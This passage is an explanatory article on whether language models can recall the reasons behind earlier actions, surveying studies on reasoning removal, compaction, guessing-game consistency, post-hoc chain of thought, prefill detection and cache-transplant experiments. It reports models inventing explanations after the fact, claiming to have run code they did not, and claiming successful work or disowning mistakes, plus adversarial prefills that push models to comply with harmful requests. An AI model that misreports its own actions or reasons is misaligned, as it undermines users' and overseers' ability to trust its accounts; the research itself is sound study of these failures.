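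The removal of earlier reasoning better explains why models later defend made-up claims than why they make them. A model that claims to have run code in the same turn as its answer still has its reasoning for that turn, so missing text can't explain the claim. In a small example from a game of twenty questions with o4-mini, posted in the same online discussion as the villager puzzle, the summary of the model's reasoning concluded that the answer to one question should be yes, but the reply directly below it was no. The summary may have been wrong. To separate the causes, researchers would need to ask one model the same follow-up questions with and without its earlier reasoning.

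The Transluce results are dated because they describe a pre-release version of a model from early 2025, and because OpenAI has since changed the default that researchers suspected of contributing to them, starting with GPT-5.6. But keeping the reasoning doesn't remove a reward for guessing or a habit of agreeing, so a current model with its full record can still claim to have done something the record doesn't show.

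### A summary in place of the conversation

Tidying a large folder can take hundreds of commands, and eventually the conversation becomes too long for the context window. Many systems then use compaction, which replaces some or all of the conversation with a summary. One version in Anthropic's developer kit starts at 100,000 tokens unless the developer picks another limit. It asks Claude to summarise the work, deletes the message history and lets Claude continue from the summary alone. In Anthropic's example, the summary is 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long.

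The standard instruction includes "Decisions made and their rationale", so the summary may include the reason for a deletion. But a summary this short can't give a reason for every file, and it might contain only a line such as "removed outdated duplicates". If the user then asks about notes_old.txt, the agent can retrieve that line and apply it to the file, even if its original reasoning mentioned the file's size, not duplicates. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details among the less suitable uses of this feature. Its newer form of compaction can keep the most recent turns word for word, which would help if the user asks soon after the deletion.

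A summary is itself an explanation after the fact, although the model usually has more of the evidence when writing it than it will have later. That advantage can disappear if another model writes the summary. Anthropic lets developers assign summaries to a faster or cheaper model, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can't read the thinking blocks of Claude Opus 5.5. If Haiku summarised Opus's work, it would have to infer any reason that appeared only in those blocks. Opus's context would then present the inference as the rationale for a decision, with nothing to distinguish it from a reason Opus had recorded.

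Developers can also give Claude a memory tool, which lets it save notes to files outside the conversation. When the context nears the limit at which old material is cleared, Claude receives a warning and can write down whatever seems important. These notes could preserve the reason for the deletion, but only if the deletion seemed worth recording before anyone complained about it.

### A different model takes over

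The model that answers the question may not be the one that deleted the file. The user may have picked another model from a menu, or the software may have switched models automatically. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* notes that a switch can happen outside the developer's own code, for example through routing software or a fallback after a refusal.

Each Claude model can read the thinking blocks of only some other models. If Claude Fable 5.1 deleted notes_old.txt and Claude Opus 5.5 is asked why, the API drops Fable's thinking blocks without an error, and Opus answers without that reasoning. Opus still receives the visible conversation, where the delete command appears as one of the assistant's own actions, so it may well reply "I deleted it because..." even though Fable deleted the file.

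If the user switches back to Fable 5.1 and the developer's program has kept the full history, Fable can read its reasoning blocks again. It might then give a different reason from the one Opus gave, and only Fable's could have come from the record. But Opus's guess is now also part of the conversation, and Fable may repeat it.

In the other direction, Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning blocks on Anthropic's own API, so if Opus had deleted the file, Fable could quote the reason exactly, despite not having deleted the file itself. This is probably the clearest sign that written reasoning gives a model no special access to its own past, because a successor with different weights can use the record equally well if it is allowed to read it.

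OpenAI's rules are similar. The API keeps reasoning when the developer moves to a more capable model in the same family, but removes it when the developer switches to another family or to a weaker model. It also removes reasoning from another organisation and, from GPT-6.2 on, reasoning that follows an edited passage. Google strongly discourages developers from inserting tool calls that Gemini did not make, but if they must import a history from another model, it lets them put a dummy signature where the reasoning would have been. Gemini can then continue from a series of actions without any of the reasoning behind them.

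Even the same model can lose access to its earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to a different account. Thinking blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. The owner of the deleted file might send the complete transcript to an outside expert, who loads it into the same model and asks the same question. The API would then drop the reasoning, and the model would answer from the rest of the transcript.

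Developers can often find out afterwards whether this has happened. The Anthropic and OpenAI APIs both return a field called input_transformations, which lists reasoning they dropped from a request. OpenAI's version also gives the cause, such as a change of model or the end of a turn. An engineer investigating the deletion can check whether the agent had its earlier reasoning when it explained itself. The owner, reading the explanation in a chat window, would need the app to pass that information on.

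## Whether there was a settled decision to remember

A record of the agent's reasoning helps only if the agent had a reason for its choice. A user who asks why the agent chose notes_old.txt assumes that it had settled on that file, for some reason, before it wrote the delete command. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption mainly with guessing games, in which a model says it has picked a secret object, word or number. This is an explicit claim about the model's own past, and researchers can check whether its later answers all fit a single secret.

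### Twenty Questions

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object at the start and stick to it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argued that a chatbot instead settles on one only when the other player gives up and asks what it was. Until then, it makes up each answer to agree with the earlier ones, and every object that fits them remains possible.

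Shanahan and colleagues' test uses the button that regenerates a chatbot's last reply. If the model had chosen an object at the start, it should name the same one each time. They wrote that the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

They gave no counts, but Shkolnikov later tried something similar with ten numbered options. When told to choose one secretly, the models later gave answers spread over all ten. When the context instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So the models could stick to a secret choice written in their context, but the instruction to choose had not made them settle on one.

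Shanahan and colleagues noted that an easy remedy is to let the model write the object down where the player can't see it. *Lying to Win* (2026), a study of deception, does this in its version of the game by requiring the model to fill in a "selected object" field at every turn, so the researchers can compare its answers with a definite choice.

### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned the argument into a theorem. It concerns agents that see only the public conversation, which includes any reasoning model whose software removes its reasoning after each turn. If $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $x_t$ is the player's new message, such an agent draws its reply from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

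$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

However, the rules of the game require a reply $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$ that also depends on the secret $s$. According to the theorem, the agent cannot guarantee both that its replies always match a fixed secret and that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible until the rules determine which one it is.

Suppose the player has found only the first letter of a six-letter word, so "planet" and "puzzle" both fit. The player guesses Z. If the secret is "puzzle", the agent must fill in two letters, and if it is "planet", the agent must say there is no Z. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent's distribution over replies is also the same and cannot be right for both words. Answering at random doesn't help, because the agent would sometimes be wrong whichever word was the secret.

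The proof assumes that the secret can vary while the text stays the same. An agent that played "planet" every time it received this prompt would also depend only on the public conversation. It would never contradict itself, and the player would still have to work out the word. The theorem therefore rules out a free choice without a record, but not a secret that follows from the prompt and the model's weights.

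The models that Baldelli and colleagues tested rarely managed this. The researchers played 50 games of Hangman with each of four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the one revealed or an alternative that fitted equally well. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and denied the alternatives.

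When the models had only the public conversation, they passed in 2% to 12% of games. When the software kept their hidden reasoning, they passed in 82% to 98%. The best of the paper's own designs, which rewrites a short block of private notes after each turn, scored between 76% and 100%. These high scores show that the models could handle the questions when they had a word to refer to. Four existing memory systems did no better than plain chat, scoring 0% to 14%. They stored what had happened in the conversation, such as the letters guessed, but the secret word had never appeared there.

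Baldelli and colleagues also played against commercial chatbots in November 2025, and one game went wrong in a different way. The summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it had picked "GALAXY". When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. Gemini had chosen a word but had not kept track of it. If the player had then asked which word it had picked at the start, "JUNGLE" would have been a plausible but wrong answer.

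Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all conceded that they had no stored word when the researchers asked them directly. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the researchers told them in the question to admit it if they couldn't see the word in the conversation.

### A five-digit number

Kocakir and Ugurdag, whose games with ChatGPT's voice mode came up earlier, used a puzzle in which every answer can be checked exactly. The host picks a secret number with five different digits that doesn't start with zero, which leaves $9 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 = 27{,}216$ possibilities. For each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. If the secret number is 12345, a guess of 12385 scores +4 and a guess of 45987 scores −2.

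Let $f(s, g)$ be the correct score for guess $g$ when the secret is $s$. After $t$ guesses with answers $r_1$ to $r_t$, the numbers that are still possible are

$$C_t = \{\, s : f(s, g_i) = r_i \ \text{for all } i \le t \,\}$$

When the host answers honestly and the guesser guesses sensibly, the median size of this set falls to 3,864 after one answer, then to 542, about 53, 5 and 1 with each further answer. If the set becomes empty, no number fits all of the host's answers.

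The first few answers are easy to fake because many numbers are still possible. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that gives a plausible score for each guess but ignores the earlier guesses and scores. It had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four and 79% after five. Even a host that took the history into account on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games, because a single mistake cannot be undone.

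In each of the five real games, ChatGPT's answers at first narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would, but eventually no number was consistent with all the answers.

| Game | Turn of first contradiction | Numbers still possible just before | Number ChatGPT named at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12450, which contradicts 8 of its 8 answers |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
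| 3 | 5 | 30 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | None; it said it had forgotten |

In game 4, the first six answers left only 73685. The researchers guessed it, and ChatGPT scored the guess +2.

The contradictions alone don't prove that ChatGPT had no number, because a host with a real number and poor arithmetic would contradict itself too. The last column is better evidence, because a host that made occasional scoring mistakes should end by naming a number that fits most of its answers, and ChatGPT never did. It could still have picked a number and lost it, as Gemini lost "GALAXY", but either way its answers were not based on the number it named at the end. The sample is only five games, all played in Turkish on one account on one day.

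### Consistent answers without a choice

A better host could avoid every contradiction and still have no number. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe one that, at each turn, picks a number at random from those still possible, scores the guess against it and then forgets it. The probability that this host gives the answer $r$ to guess $g_t$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{|\{\, s \in C_{t-1} : f(s, g_t) = r \,\}|}{|C_{t-1}|}$$

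An honest host that drew its secret at random before the game gives each answer with the same probability as the other host, since every number still in $C_{t-1}$ is equally likely to be its secret. Any given game is therefore as likely with one host as with the other. In the simulations, the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

In ChatGPT's first game, three numbers were still possible before the contradiction, and each would have produced a different score. A forgetful host at that point would pick one of the three scores at random, and its number would not be settled until then. If it later claimed to have been thinking of that number since the beginning, the claim would be false even though it fit every answer in the game.

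The folder agent's explanation has the same weakness, since it could fit everything in the log and still have been made up after the deletion.

For the game, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program outside the model draw the number and publish a hash of it before the first guess. A hash is a code that doesn't reveal the number but that anyone can later check against it. An agent's unwritten reasons have no such code, so evidence that a reason came first has to come from the model's internal states at the time.

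### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". One might expect a model that writes one token at a time to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

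The researchers approximated parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features, units that each tend to respond to a recognisable idea. They traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

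These features affected what Claude wrote. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like", which leads into a comparison with a rabbit. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Claude ended the line with it in 70% of cases. When they tested the change at different positions, it worked only at the line break.

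So a model can form a plan without writing it down, and the cache preserves that plan in the model's states at a particular earlier token. If someone later asked Claude whether it had been aiming for "rabbit", information that could support a correct answer would still be available. The experiment doesn't test whether Claude would use it.

It also doesn't show that Claude always plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Claude improvised the other poems or their tools failed to detect a plan.

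### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined whether a model settles on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. They gave five small Gemma and Qwen models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about the Second World War contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's internal states at the colon.

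From 500 training examples per task, they averaged the states that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, the closer the state at the colon lies to this direction, the more strongly it predicts a "yes". A simple tool like this for reading information from internal states is called a probe. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

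Cox and colleagues also changed the written reasoning in answers that had been correct, either replacing it with dots or editing it to point to the wrong answer.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answers that changed with dots | Answers that changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
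| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms and social norms, the states at the colon predicted the final answer almost perfectly, and most answers stayed the same without the reasoning. Pushing the states along the direction $w$ while the model wrote also flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. When the researchers pushed one model towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, it supported its answer by writing that Messi is a basketball player.

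However, the probe may detect something more general than a decision. Cox and colleagues think it picks up ideas such as "implausible", which determine the answer to a particular question but are not themselves a decision to answer no. The pushes also continued while the model was writing its final answer, so part of their effect may have come from that last step. The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe predicted its answers well only for anachronisms, and pushing its states had almost no effect.

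*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of two much larger reasoning models, suggests that the difficulty of the question makes a big difference. The models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At each point in the reasoning, a probe predicted the final answer from the model's internal states, and a second language model tried to infer it from the text so far.

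On the easier test, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A probe trained on shuffled answers was right 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the method wasn't solving the questions itself. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from the first step to the last. One of these responses answered a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed.

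Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one, so on hard questions the answer emerged in the states and in the text at about the same pace. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs…* found a similar division in three other model families, with less evidence of answers fixed in advance when the questions needed step-by-step mathematics.

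*Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind much of the study, describes a practical check that stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on the easier test while keeping 97% of the accuracy, but it saved only 33% of the tokens on the harder test.

The gap between probe and reader shows that written reasoning can be preserved in full and still have begun after the answer was more or less settled. A model that later quotes this reasoning and says it weighed all four options would describe the text accurately but might be wrong about how it reached the answer. The gap does not show privileged access, because the researchers told the reader not to solve the questions itself. An observer who knew what "New World Order" meant could have predicted the model's answer from the question alone.

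### A tendency is not yet a choice

An early state that favours one answer doesn't guarantee the model will give it. At Claude's line break, both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, misleading reasoning still changed more than half of the answers. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models hold such answers "defeasibly", meaning later text can overturn them.

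Hangman is an even clearer case. Baldelli and colleagues found that models had favourite words, with GPT-OSS 120B revealing "planet" especially often and GPT-OSS 20B preferring "python". These preferences come from training, so they exist before the game starts. If a preference were strong enough to produce the same word every time, it would work as an unwritten secret. But the model draws each word at random from its probabilities, so with a weaker preference it may reveal "planet" in one copy of the conversation and another word in the next. With only the public conversation, GPT-OSS 120B kept to one word in just 12% of games. A model that says "I was thinking of planet" may therefore be naming a word it often picks, even though it hadn't settled on that word earlier in the game.

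Whether there was anything to remember therefore depends on the case. Claude had a plan for its rhyme, and DeepSeek-R1 probably had its answer to the history question before it began to reason. ChatGPT probably never had a five-digit number. For the folder agent, an engineer could adapt Shanahan and colleagues' test by restoring the conversation to just before the agent began to write the delete command and running the model from there a hundred times. If the agent deletes notes_old.txt nearly every time, the decision was settled by then, and it makes sense to look for what settled it. If it deletes that file only 60 times and another file the rest of the time, the agent has no settled decision to remember.

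## How a model tells its own earlier words from inserted ones

A model that had settled on an answer should be able to notice when somebody replaces it with a different one. Researchers can easily make the replacement, because a model sees its own side of a conversation only as text. Many interfaces let a developer write the beginning of the model's turn, or all of it, before the model continues. Developers call the inserted text a prefill. A delete command that somebody typed into the folder agent's turn would look exactly like one the agent had written.

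Nothing in the model's computation marks the insertion either. Derek Shiller points out in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* that a model processes an inserted word in the same way as one it has produced. The only difference is that the software did not draw the inserted word from the model's probabilities. To recognise an insertion, the model therefore has to compare the word in its turn with what it was about to say. The task then tests the model's memory of its intentions, if an intention is simply the model's prediction of its own next words.

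### Two ways to check a word

Suppose a user asks a model for the first word that comes to mind on reading a sentence about a painting, and the model's turn contains "bread". The model could work out afresh what it would have said and find that "bread" is very unlikely, which is reconstruction. It could also read the prediction that its cached states held just before "bread" appeared, which is retrieval. Intermediate cases are possible, because a model can draw on anything from the words of the sentence to a nearly finished prediction.

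Both routes normally give the same answer, since the same weights make the same prediction from the same text. Both can also be wrong, because random sampling sometimes picks a very unlikely word, which the model would then reasonably classify as inserted.

A correct verdict therefore doesn't show how the model reached it. A more informative experiment changes the model's earlier states while keeping the words the same, then checks whether the verdict changes.

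### The word "bread"

Lindsey ran this experiment on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In each trial, Lindsey gave the model a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked it to say immediately what word it thought of. Lindsey filled the model's turn with an unrelated word and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

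Lindsey then used concept injection to make it seem that the model had been thinking of the word. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's internal states as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the states over the sentence, before the inserted word, and left the visible conversation unchanged. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when the injection was in the right range of layers.

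Several controls make this result more convincing. In some trials, Lindsey injected the pattern for a different, random word to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Lindsey also asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the injection had not overwritten it. In the most important control, Lindsey moved the matching pattern to the question after the inserted word. This had no similar effect, so the model was not just more willing to accept "bread" whenever something had activated the idea of bread. These controls also help answer critics of concept injection such as Singh and colleagues, who argue that models may be reacting to any irregularity and not to their own states in particular.

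The injection worked best in a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through had no effect, although that layer had worked best in Lindsey's other tests of injected concepts. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of self-report. In this case, Lindsey suggests, attention heads may compare the word that appeared, represented in their query, with the word that the earlier states favoured, represented in their keys. A prediction stored about halfway through the model would leave plenty of later layers for this comparison.

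Disowning fell most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and fell less in many of the other Claude models. For each model, Lindsey reported the largest fall across all layers and injection strengths tested, measured against whichever control had the lower rate of disowning. That choice of control is strict, but picking the best setting favours the model, so some of the smaller falls may be due to chance.

When Opus 4.1 accepted an inserted word, it sometimes also explained why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the other, it tried to justify "bread", then seemed to find its justification bizarre and backed away from it. Both explanations were made up, since Lindsey had inserted the word.

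### What the earlier states contain

The experiment shows that states from before the word affect the verdict, but it doesn't fully separate the two routes. The model can look back at the sentence only through its cached states, which Lindsey altered, so a model that worked out its answer afresh from them might also arrive at "bread". The copying test shows only whether the model can still read the words of the sentence, not whether a second attempt at the answer would be unaffected by the injected idea.

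Shiller raises a different objection. Models learn from internet text, in which people sometimes type nonsense and then blame the cat for walking on the keyboard. To predict such text, a model has to detect when a word doesn't fit, and comparing the word with expectations it has already stored would save work. The injected pattern may represent "bread" as a natural word at this point, not as a word the model meant to say. Shiller calls this "efficient reutilization" and doubts that it amounts to introspection.

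This objection only partly weakens the case for access to the past, because a model that reuses a stored expectation is still reading a state left by its earlier processing. But the expectation may apply to any speaker, not just the model. Researchers could test this by putting the odd word in the user's turn and asking the model whether the user meant it. If the same injection made the model say yes, the stored state would be an expectation about the conversation, and "intention" would be a misleading name for it.

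In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) used states from a real prompt instead of an added pattern. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to report whether somebody had prefilled its answer. Across five topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%. Haggis is a reasonable answer to the question, so the model was detecting something subtler than an irrelevant word.

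G. and Lindsey then replaced the cached states over the user's words with those from a prompt of the same length that asked about haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The reverse swap could make the model label answers it had written freely as prefilled, and did so at some point in the reply for all eight topics they tried. Swapping the states changed the model's judgment even after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on it.

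G. and Lindsey interpret the states over the user's words as a stored intention. But cached states follow from the text, so replacing all the states over a message is much like giving the model a different message to look back on. A model that looks back on a request to describe haggis will predict an answer about haggis, whatever it intended earlier. Lindsey's "bread" experiment is better in this respect because it left the original sentence in place.

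### Longer insertions

A random word is an easy case. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, tested more plausible text. The researchers began with 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that the model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They inserted the beginning of a line of reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply, then asked the model whether all of its previous text was its own.

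Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that argued against its usual choice, depending on the kind of insertion. It never mistook unaltered text for an insertion. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost no insertions.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model returned to its usual choice despite the insertion. Opus 4.5 did so in 49% of cases with inserted reasoning, and in about half of those it still said all the text was its own. A model with a stable preference would give its usual answer every time, so returning to that answer isn't evidence of memory.

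To separate style from content, the researchers had other models reword the insertions without changing the argument. The table shows how each factor multiplied the odds of detection, and how an opposing argument multiplied the odds that the model would depart from the inserted position. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Detection: reworded by another model | Detection: argues against usual choice | Departure: argues against usual choice |
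|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 (not significant) | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

The Claude models detected insertions mainly by their style, while Gemini 3 Flash relied on the opinion expressed. When Opus 4.5 could reason before its verdict, it cited a mismatch in voice in 77% of the inserted openings it detected and 69% of the earlier replies. In half of the earlier replies, it pointed out that the reply contradicted its own later answer. A reader who knew how Opus writes could use the same cues without access to its internal states.

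For inserted reasoning, 97% of Opus's explanations mentioned the structure of the text, chiefly a visible thinking block that Opus rarely writes for casual questions. The block was there because the researchers couldn't insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models. Opus's highest detection rate therefore owes a lot to the way they ran the test. (These stated cues are explanations after the fact too, although the effect of rewording independently supports the ones about style.)

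How the question was asked also mattered. On inserted reasoning that opposed its preference, Opus scored 72% with the standard question and 96% when it could reason first, where guessing would score 50%. Reasoning first probably helps because the model can examine the text for clues. Opus did worse when the question asked whether it had written every word but didn't mention prefill attacks. Models hardly ever objected without being asked. In a separate test where they only had to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the change.

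Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open models after inserting openings that led them to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. On average, the models said they had meant 25.3% of these replies. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed no useful ability to tell these replies from ordinary ones. The right answer is also less clear than with "bread", because the researchers wrote only the opening and the model wrote the rest.

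Qwen3-14B did best, claiming only 12.7% of the altered replies, 74 percentage points below its rate for ordinary ones. But when the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with its response, it almost always said no, whether or not they had. When they inserted harmless, irrelevant openings instead, the Qwen models' answers to Lindsey's question no longer distinguished altered replies from ordinary ones. Qwen was apparently disowning harmful content, so its denials are weak evidence about whether it remembered writing the text. This explanation doesn't cover every model, because the Gemma models tested with harmless openings could still tell altered replies from ordinary ones.

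Success can also bias a model's judgment of which work is its own. When Wang and colleagues showed models records of software repairs, some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim the successful ones as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that nearly any of the records were its own, including most of its own successes. An agent with either habit might deny having deleted notes_old.txt simply because the deletion was a mistake.

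### Recognising one's own text

Other researchers have tested whether models can recognise complete texts they wrote earlier, and the results seem to conflict. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models a mixture of texts by all ten. The models named the right author about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked only whether a text was their own, most scored below the 90% they could have reached by always saying no. Shiller notes that this second test is harsh. Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model could have some evidence that it wrote a text and still be right to answer no.

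In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differences in test design. They tested up to 21 models and balanced each model's own texts against those of others. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the texts appeared in the user's message than in the model's own turn. Models also tended to claim whichever text they judged to be better. This tendency helps a strong model tell its own text from a weak model's, but it can push accuracy below chance when the other text comes from a stronger model.

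The test most like looking back on a conversation puts a single text in the model's own turn. After adjusting for differences in model strength, every model's estimated accuracy on this test was within five percentage points of chance. Another model's competent answer may be too similar to what the model would have said for it to notice the difference, whereas the word "bread" after a sentence about a painting is very easy to notice.

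The internal states may still carry information about authorship that the model doesn't use in its verdict. G. and Lindsey had five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. They then split the effect of their haggis swap into a part related to surprise and uncertainty and a part that was not. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the whole effect. Llama apparently judged authorship by something other than how familiar the text was.

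### A verdict and the reason for it

The "bread" trials show that a state can shape a model's report without making the report true. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word after the injection, its answer depended on states from before the word, as retrieval requires. But the model had not chosen the word, and an outsider who read the conversation would have been right to call "bread" an accident. Lindsey had in effect planted a false memory, and the model answered wrongly because it was sensitive to its own states.

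The explanation that followed is a separate claim and needs separate evidence. "I meant to say it" answers a yes-or-no question, which a model can settle by checking whether the word matches what its earlier states favoured. A match doesn't indicate why those states favoured the word. In the altered trials they did so because Lindsey had added a pattern, and an accurate reply would have been that "bread" had been in mind for no known reason. Opus instead made up a reason. (People in choice-blindness experiments likewise defend choices they never made.)

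A single reply can therefore combine a claim based on the model's earlier states with a reason that is not, and state both with equal confidence. If the folder agent says, "Yes, I meant to delete notes_old.txt, because it was an outdated copy", its earlier states may support the claim that it meant to delete the file. To test the reason it gives, a researcher would have to change whatever made the agent favour that file and see whether the stated reason changed too. Lindsey's experiment changed which word the model seemed to have intended, but not the reason for intending it.

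## Experiments that change the stored states and leave the words alone

If an agent says "I meant to delete it", the user still doesn't know what it based the decision on. A readme file in the folder may have said that old copies could be deleted, or the agent may have just assumed so. If the user asks which it was, the agent could reread the readme and infer that it must have followed that advice, or it could use information that its earlier processing left in the cached states. In an ordinary conversation, nobody can tell from the answer which of these happened, because the same text and weights always produce the same cached states.

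Researchers can separate the text from the states by editing the states directly. Suppose a model has read a document and answered a question, and someone now asks where the answer came from. Everything the model can use from the earlier conversation reaches it through the cache, so its report is

$$R = f(D, S, q)$$

where $D$ stands for the cached states over the document, $S$ for those over the first question and its answer, and $q$ for the new question. Two conversations can have the same first question and answer, word for word, and still differ in $S$, because those states also reflect the document that came before. A researcher can therefore copy $S$ from one conversation into the other without changing a visible word. If the report changes, the words can't be the cause. Changing $D$ and keeping $S$ tests whether the model goes back to the document.

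### Document or memory

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit. They tested four open models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 155 simple facts such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?" and then labelled its answer as coming from the document ("context") or from its prior knowledge ("knowledge").

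The document stated the true fact, stated a false one (that the capital is Tokyo), gave a fact about another country or was unrelated to the question. The researchers instructed the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted their knowledge. The models normally reported "context" as their source after a true or false statement about France and "knowledge" after the other documents. They could therefore answer "Paris" in two conversations and correctly give a different source in each. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could move states between conversations without misaligning them.

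A model might produce its report by rereading the document and checking whether it supports the answer. It might compare the answer with its own knowledge and conclude that "Tokyo" must have come from somewhere else. Or it might read a trace left from when it answered. The table shows what happened in all four models when the researchers edited the cache between the answer and the question about its source.

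| Edit | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the document | 0% |
| Replace a false statement about the subject with an irrelevant fact | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant fact with a sentence that states the answer | 0% |
| Copy in question-and-answer states from a conversation with the opposite report | 100% |
| Copy them in from a conversation with the same kind of document | 0% |

The models could read the replacement documents and quoted them correctly when asked. A model could therefore answer "Tokyo", quote a document about Ottawa, and still say that "Tokyo" came from the document. That report is correct about the past, although the text now in the cache contradicts it.

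When the researchers removed the document and asked Qwen3-32B to repeat it, the model made one up from its own answer in 26% of cases. It apparently retrieved the source of its answer but reconstructed the document's contents.

In the transplants, both conversations had the same answer. For example, the model might have answered "Paris" in one after reading that Paris is the capital, and in the other after reading a sentence about snow. When Afendulev and colleagues copied the question-and-answer states from the first conversation into the second, the model reported "context", although its document was still about snow. Neither rereading the document nor comparing the answer with the model's knowledge can explain the change, because the document and the answer stayed the same. Rereading and comparison may still have played a part earlier, when the model computed the states.

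The result also held for longer documents. With paragraphs from Wikipedia, between 97.2% and 100% of reports followed the transplanted states.

### Which part of the states matters

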